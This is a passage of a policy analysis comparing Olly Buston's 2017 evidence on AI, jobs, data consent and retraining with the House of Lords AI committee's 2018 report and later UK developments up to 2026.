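School reform could do little for most of the workers in Buston's forecasts. He expected up to 40% of jobs in some constituencies to be at high risk by the early 2030s, when a child who started primary school in 2017 would be in their late teens. Nearly everyone in those jobs would already have left school. Lifelong learning would matter more to them, but it would have to teach skills other than creativity if Buston was right about the difficulty of teaching creativity to 44-year-olds.

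In its written evidence (AIC0121), Future Advocacy used Accenture as its example of successful retraining. According to the 2018 report, which cites this evidence, Richard Lumb credited reskilling for the lack of redundancies at the company. Future Advocacy also warned that planned lorry convoys, due to go on trial by the end of 2018, were a risk to an industry with 2.2 million employees.

Retraining was much more promising for Accenture's staff than it would be for lorry drivers. A consultancy can move staff to other work in the same firm, and many of them will be well educated. Susskind said in his written evidence that drivers made redundant by autonomous vehicles would rarely have the background to retrain easily as, for example, software engineers. This difficulty, which Buston's proposals for schools did not address, may be why he also wanted financial support for people who lost their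 jobs.

### Consent and personal data

Lord St John asked at Question 103 whether companies should pay people for their data, how to value it and how to keep it safe. Buston called for "a new deal on data between governments, businesses and citizens", in which people would have more control over what companies did with their information. He did not say whether he favoured payment.

Buston criticised the way companies get consent to use people's data. He said users tick a box without reading the terms, companies know this, and users know that companies know. He called this a "slightly farcical social dance" and thought it a fragile basis for businesses that depend on data. He described the normal arrangement as "You can have my data for eternity and here's my friend's data". He wanted people to give consent for a specific period and purpose.

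Part of what Buston asked for was already in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was due to take effect in May 2018. It required companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and keep it no longer than necessary. Buston wanted people to be able to control their data in practice. He recognised the main difficulty, that constant requests for permission could become "horrifically time-consuming", and suggested software "data assistants" to manage permissions on a person's behalf.

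Clement-Jones then suggested blockchain as another possible tool, and Buston agreed. A blockchain is a shared record, copied across many computers, that is very hard to alter. Buston thought it might help people share parts of their data for particular purposes. A blockchain could log who had permission to use which data, but it is a poor place to store the data itself if consent is meant to expire, because its records are hard to delete.

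A company might delete someone's data when the agreed period ends but keep an AI system trained on it, a further problem that Buston did not raise at the hearing. A time limit would offer little protection unless the rules also covered the trained system.

Buston thought that stronger control over data might change which companies succeed. Investors at the time favoured firms with "giant swathes of data". If data became harder to hoard, a company's value might depend more on how inventive its algorithms were. He introduced this as "not a very good answer". The effect is uncertain because the rules could also protect the companies that already had the most data, since large firms can more easily afford to ask millions of people for permission.

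Moore and Susskind were more interested in the value of the data than in consent. Moore wanted the country to capture that value "for the benefit of all", and expected devices such as phone attachments for medical scans to produce far more data. Susskind worried about the cost of working out what each person's data was worth and paying them for it. He returned to the larger questions of who owns the technology and how to share the wealth from it.

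At the inquiry's last session, the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter raised a more basic objection to relying on consent. He said it would be impossible to tell everybody, in every situation, that they were giving data away, and that regulation was more appropriate than personal responsibility. Data assistants would reduce the number of decisions people had to make, but they could only help with data collection that people or their software knew about.

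### Public debate and a minister for AI

Buston wanted more public discussion of jobs and, above all, data. At Question 102 he said that government, employers and others all had a role. Susskind wanted the government to lead, and his model was Mary Warnock's work in the early 1980s on test-tube babies, which had brought the scientific and ethical issues to public attention. Moore thought nobody had asked the affected workers how they would like their jobs to change, and she wanted them to help design the technology.

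Edgerton later told the committee that it would do the public a disservice to say that AI would be the major influence on their children's job prospects, because other things, such as Brexit, would probably matter more. This is a fair warning against a campaign to worry people, which Baroness Grender's question had partly suggested. It applies less to Moore's proposal, because workers can help to choose a new system without a national forecast.

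At Question 104, Susskind proposed a minister for artificial intelligence, perhaps in the Cabinet Office. The government already had a minister for digital policy, but Susskind wanted someone who would work across government, encourage departments to use AI and think about its legal implications. Buston supported this as "an interesting idea". He said MPs had mentioned artificial intelligence 19 times in the Commons in the previous year, more than ever before. He also said ministers, civil servants and the Opposition were not grappling with it enough.

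Nineteen mentions is very few for a technology that he expected to affect jobs in every constituency. The number does not measure how much work civil servants were doing, and Buston gave only his impression of that. He also backed Moore's recommendation that the committee pay close attention to how the benefits of AI were distributed, and added his own, for a White Paper on education.

### How much of the hearing concerned ethics

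Very little of the evidence on 14 November concerned ethics, apart from data and the fair sharing of gains and losses. The House of Lords had listed ethical issues among the inquiry's topics, but the committee asked mostly about work, skills and the economy. When asked about schools, Moore said they taught young people remarkably little about ethics, data and privacy. Susskind said that society might want to set moral limits on what machines should do, and listed areas of law that AI would affect.

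At the hearing, Buston did not discuss prejudice in automated decisions, systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, autonomous weapons, or the danger of losing control of very advanced AI. He mentioned armed forces once, as investors in the technology. He called for more girls to study STEM because of the shortage of women in the industry, but did not connect this with how AI systems treat people.

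The committee heard other witnesses on these subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, appeared at its first session. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave evidence later.

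## What the committee's 2018 report took up and left out

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report five months after Buston gave evidence. The report cites him or Future Advocacy in at least ten paragraphs of its chapters on work and on living with AI. Six of these paragraphs use the written submission (AIC0121), two use the constituency report, and three use what Buston said at the hearing, including one that also uses the submission.

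The table sorts his main points into four classes. "Credited" means the committee named him or Future Advocacy. "Shared" means the committee took a similar view, but other witnesses had offered it too. "Absent" means the idea appears neither in the committee's summary nor in its recommendations on work, education and inequality. "Contrary" means the committee tended towards the opposite view. Some points fall into two classes because the committee reported his view and then reached its own.

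| Buston's or Future Advocacy's point | What the committee did (paragraph) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Automation will affect regions very differently | Cited him (224, 269) and asked the government for a plan (276) | Credited |
| A job that machines could do may not be automated | Cited the submission (228) | Credited |
| Few people are worried about their jobs | Printed the poll (229) | Credited |
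| Retraining can prevent redundancies | Cited the submission (233) and backed a national scheme (236) | Credited, shared |
| Schools should teach creativity as well as STEM | Cited the submission (243) and defended arts subjects (250) | Credited, shared |
| Basic income has potential and needs pilots | Cited him (271) but was "not yet convinced" (275) | Credited, contrary |
| The government should consider new taxes | Described a robot tax (272) but recommended nothing | Credited, absent |
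| The government should study the effects on jobs | Called for continuing analysis (231) | Shared |
| The government has neglected the downsides | Made a similar criticism on inequality (273) | Shared |
| Britain should invest in AI and attract foreign talent | Proposed a growth fund and more visas (summary) | Shared |
| People need more control over their data | Supported data portability (summary) | Shared |
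| Consent should cover a set period and purpose | No such proposal | Absent |
| Workers need financial and psychological support | No such proposal | Absent |
| Education needs a White Paper | No such proposal | Absent |
| The UK should have a minister for AI | No such proposal | Absent |
| New jobs may not make up for those lost | Believed that new jobs would appear (236) | Contrary |

### The forecasts and the phrase "evidence light"

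The committee listed the constituency report among "a number of important recent reports" on automation, alongside work by two other think tanks, the RSA and the Institute for Public Policy Research. It said Future Advocacy argued that the net effect on jobs might be fairly neutral, but that regions would diverge according to their economic strengths and weaknesses. It also printed the PwC percentages for transport, manufacturing and retail that Future Advocacy had used in its calculation. It omitted the constituency estimates, which ran from about 20% to 40%, from this discussion.

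Four paragraphs later, the committee cited AIC0121 for the caution, which PwC had also given, that employers may not automate every job they could.

Between these two passages, the committee misattributed a phrase to Buston, writing that he and Moore "concurred that many predictions were 'evidence light'". In the transcript, only Moore used those words. Buston spoke next and agreed with Susskind's words, "we are feeling our way".

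Buston had accepted that the forecasts were uncertain, so the committee came close to his meaning. But he had also defended this kind of research, which his own figures depended on, as worth doing and improving. Anyone who read only the 2018 report might think he had dismissed it.

The committee concluded that forecasts of jobs lost and created were "inevitably speculative", and that there was an urgent need to analyse AI's effects "on an ongoing basis". Buston had also asked for more research, but he wanted to know in advance which places and industries would suffer. Monitoring avoids relying on a doubtful forecast, but officials may see the damage only once it has started, which is late to start designing the regional support he had in mind.

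The committee was more confident than Buston that new jobs would be created. It referred to "the new jobs and professions we believe will be created", while he had said there was much less agreement about job creation than about job losses. In its summary, the committee also treated a world without work as a distraction from more ordinary risks.

### The poll

At the hearing, Buston had quoted a poll in which 28% of people were worried about job losses in their area. The committee printed the answers to a different question from the same poll, which asked whether people feared that AI would replace them in their own job in the near future. It concluded that the public were much less concerned about their own jobs than many experts were.

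The chart includes a category for people who were not working, which confirms that the 7% who said they were worried were a share of all adults, not of workers.

The committee then cited two surveys that had found more concern. The think tank Demos questioned 1,234 adults in October 2017, the same month that Future Advocacy's poll closed, and 35% saw a risk to their current job from AI and automation. In an international survey for the chip designer Arm, 57% were concerned that AI might become a risk to their jobs. Different wording probably explains some of the gap. A person can see a risk from "future developments" without worrying about the near future, so the Demos figure does not show that Future Advocacy's was wrong.

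The committee said the government should build public confidence in using AI and explain the risks, without trying to promote an entirely positive view. It did not say that people should worry more.

### Retraining

The committee took the examples of Accenture's reskilling and the planned lorry convoys from AIC0121. Both appear in its discussion of the National Retraining Scheme, which the government announced in the Autumn Budget of 2017, about a week after Buston's hearing.

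The scheme was to start with £64 million and focus on digital and construction skills, under a partnership of the government, the employers' body CBI and the Trades Union Congress. The committee supported it and recommended that industry match the government's money. It also wanted the people retrained to reflect the wider population, and ministers to learn from the problems of the Apprenticeship Levy, a charge on large employers to pay for training.

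None of these conditions came from the passages of AIC0121 that the committee cited. The condition about representation is closer to Accenture's evidence, in which the company asked for priority for people left behind by earlier technologies, including women, minorities and disabled people.

The £64 million was also small compared with the danger Future Advocacy had described. If industry had matched it and all the money had gone to the 2.2 million people in haulage and logistics, it would have come to about £58 each. That was far too little to prepare lorry drivers for new occupations, even though the committee called the £64 million an initial investment and not all those workers would have needed retraining at once.

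Two other witnesses, Dr Ian Morgan and Brian Joyce, told the committee that university applications from mature students had fallen by around 50% in five years, partly because of high fees. They thought financial support for people who wanted to retrain would be "invaluable". Buston had asked for financial and psychological support for people who lost their jobs, but the committee's recommendation on retraining included neither.

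### Schools

Future Advocacy's evidence (AIC0121) called for schools to teach more STEM and coding, together with creativity, adaptability, caring and interpersonal skills. Future Advocacy expected the non-technical skills to give people an advantage over machines for longer. The committee quoted this and later warned the government not to expand computing "at the expense of arts and humanities subjects". It gave a similar reason, that it expected creative, contextual and analytical skills to become more important.

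Other witnesses had made the argument about arts subjects more directly. Andrew Orlowski, executive editor of the technology website The Register, complained that his children's primary school taught algorithms every week but history and art only once or twice a term. Future Advocacy had asked for creativity, which schools could also teach in science lessons. The committee's warning did not mention caring skills, which had been part of Future Advocacy's case.

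Buston wanted a White Paper to rethink the education system. The committee's proposals were narrower, and many built on measures the government had already announced. The committee welcomed £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers, asked ministers to set up the planned National Centre for Computing quickly, and wanted teachers to have more time for training. It also wanted to restore the social and ethical content that an early draft of the computing curriculum had contained. Its source for the missing content was Miles Berry, who had helped write the draft, although Moore had also complained at Buston's hearing that schools taught little about ethics.

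### Regional inequality

The committee came closest to Buston's main concern in its section on inequality, which reported him as saying that most of London might do well while parts of the Midlands and the north suffered most. The footnote cites Question 97, but he made the point about the north and the Midlands at Question 96. He did not say at the hearing that London would do well, and the only London constituency he mentioned, Hayes and Harlington, had the highest risk in the country. The remark about London may reflect his think tank's map.

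The committee was pleased with the Industrial Strategy White Paper's plans for regional development. But it found that the government had "not explicitly engaged" with inequality caused by AI and automation, either in the White Paper or in its evidence to the inquiry. Buston's complaint that ministers were neglecting the downsides of AI therefore still held for inequality after the White Paper.

The committee called the risk of greater regional inequality "very real". It asked the government to set out plans to deal with this risk as part of the Industrial Strategy, and wanted the Social Mobility Commission to cover AI in its annual report. All four members of that commission had recently resigned over a lack of progress, as the committee noted, so it was a weak choice for the job. The recommendation also left ministers to decide what support the affected places should receive.

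### Basic income and tax

The committee listed Future Advocacy as one of seven contributors interested in basic income and supportive of pilots. It also listed Buston among those with reservations, because he had said that people get a sense of purpose from work. This was a fair account, since he had expressed both views.

Buston had wanted the government to run basic income pilots. The committee preferred to wait for results from Scotland, where four areas were designing schemes with £100,000 from the Scottish Government's draft budget. Civil servants had estimated that a national scheme would cost around £12.3 billion. The committee expected the design work to take 12 to 18 months, with results several years later.

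On tax, the committee used Future Advocacy's written submission (AIC0121) but left out what Buston said at the hearing, where he was more doubtful about taxing robots. In the submission, Future Advocacy raised the idea of a robot tax on companies that automate, which could help pay for retraining and replace lost income tax and National Insurance. The committee said those two sources provided almost 60% of tax revenue. Future Advocacy also said the idea needed more work to make sure it did not hinder innovation. The committee made no recommendation on tax.

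### Data, ethics and regulation

The committee supported data portability, which lets people move their personal data from one service to another, and data trusts, the sharing frameworks proposed in the Hall-Pesenti Review. It also described projects, including Solid, led by Sir Tim Berners-Lee, that would let people store their data themselves and decide who could use it. Buston had suggested software "data assistants" that would do a similar job, but the committee did not cite him in this discussion.

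Data portability and data trusts do not solve the problem Buston described, which is that people tick a box and give a company their data indefinitely. Someone can take a copy of their data to a new service while the old one keeps using it. Data trusts mainly help organisations share data with one another.

The committee also proposed five principles for an ethical code. Under these principles, AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and respect people's data rights and privacy. Everyone should have the right to an education that allows them to flourish alongside AI, and no AI system should have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The principles on data and education resemble parts of Buston's evidence, but they are so general that almost any witness could have agreed with them.

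The committee thought AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage" and preferred to rely on existing regulators. Buston had not asked for such regulation at the hearing.

### Why citations and resemblances do not prove influence

A footnote shows that the drafter found a piece of evidence useful, but not that the evidence changed a member's mind. The committee may have reached its view first and then looked for a good example. This could easily have happened with Future Advocacy's Accenture example. The committee listed seven other contributors who supported retraining before it cited the example, and the government had already announced its scheme.

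Similarity between the report and Buston's evidence is an even weaker sign that he influenced it. Buston told members that people would keep jobs needing creativity, empathy, interpersonal skills or dexterity the longest. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, had given the committee almost the same list in writing: creativity, social interaction, manual dexterity and intelligence. If the committee had copied the idea from either, the report's wording would not show which.

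A witness can also influence a committee without being cited in a footnote, since members may remember a figure and use it when they question another witness.

The strongest evidence of Buston's influence would be an idea that only he put forward and that the committee adopted and credited to him. Regional inequality comes closest, but he was not alone in raising it. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, another witness to the inquiry, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2018 that retraining policy had to take account of places. The Bishop of Oxford, a member of the committee, knew the problem from his years in Yorkshire.

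### What happened after 2018

The government replied to the report in June 2018, and the Lords debated it on 19 November. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Viscount Chandos praised the report as a demonstration of how well temporary committees can deal with new technology.

In October 2020, ministers made the National Retraining Scheme part of the wider National Skills Fund. That December, the Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up report, "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency". The committee wanted the AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the government, to identify the industries most at risk and the skills they lacked. Buston had asked for similar research on particular sectors three years earlier.

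By 2026 the government had set up the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which could carry out the continuing analysis the committee had recommended. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the Lords in April that the unit would monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs and advise on policy. In June she said in a written answer that it had published an initial assessment. Both statements are on the website Parallel Parliament.

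In a February exchange recorded in the House of Lords' *AI* (2026), one member worried that the government had not tested a scenario in which AI destroyed jobs much faster than it created them. Lord Leong, replying for the government, pointed to the unit and to a plan to give 10 million workers essential AI skills. Buston had raised the same uncertainty about new jobs in 2017.

The plan for 10 million workers has a different purpose from the old retraining scheme. Lord Leong described it as giving people the skills to develop and adopt AI. That may help an office worker keep a job that is changing, but it would do much less for a driver who needs a new occupation. The later House of Lords exchange *Employment* records a further £187 million for digital skills and £20 million for an alliance to redesign early-career jobs. A member also cited an Open University survey in which 42% of young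 people outside work, education and training said AI was threatening their job prospects. That figure is not comparable with Future Advocacy's poll, which covered all adults.

The committee was waiting for results from Scotland, but none came. In 2020, the group studying basic income there reported that a pilot was desirable but not feasible at the time, partly because the UK government would have to change the tax and benefit systems.

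Susskind had proposed a minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, and Buston supported the proposal. The UK has since appointed ministers for AI, but in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Viscount Camrose became minister for AI and intellectual property in 2023, and Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI and online safety in September 2025. Both were junior ministers.

At least one member of the committee no longer supports its advice against AI-specific regulation. Lord Holmes, who asked Buston in 2017 for his single recommendation, opened a debate in the House of Lords (2026) on 4 June by calling for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now".
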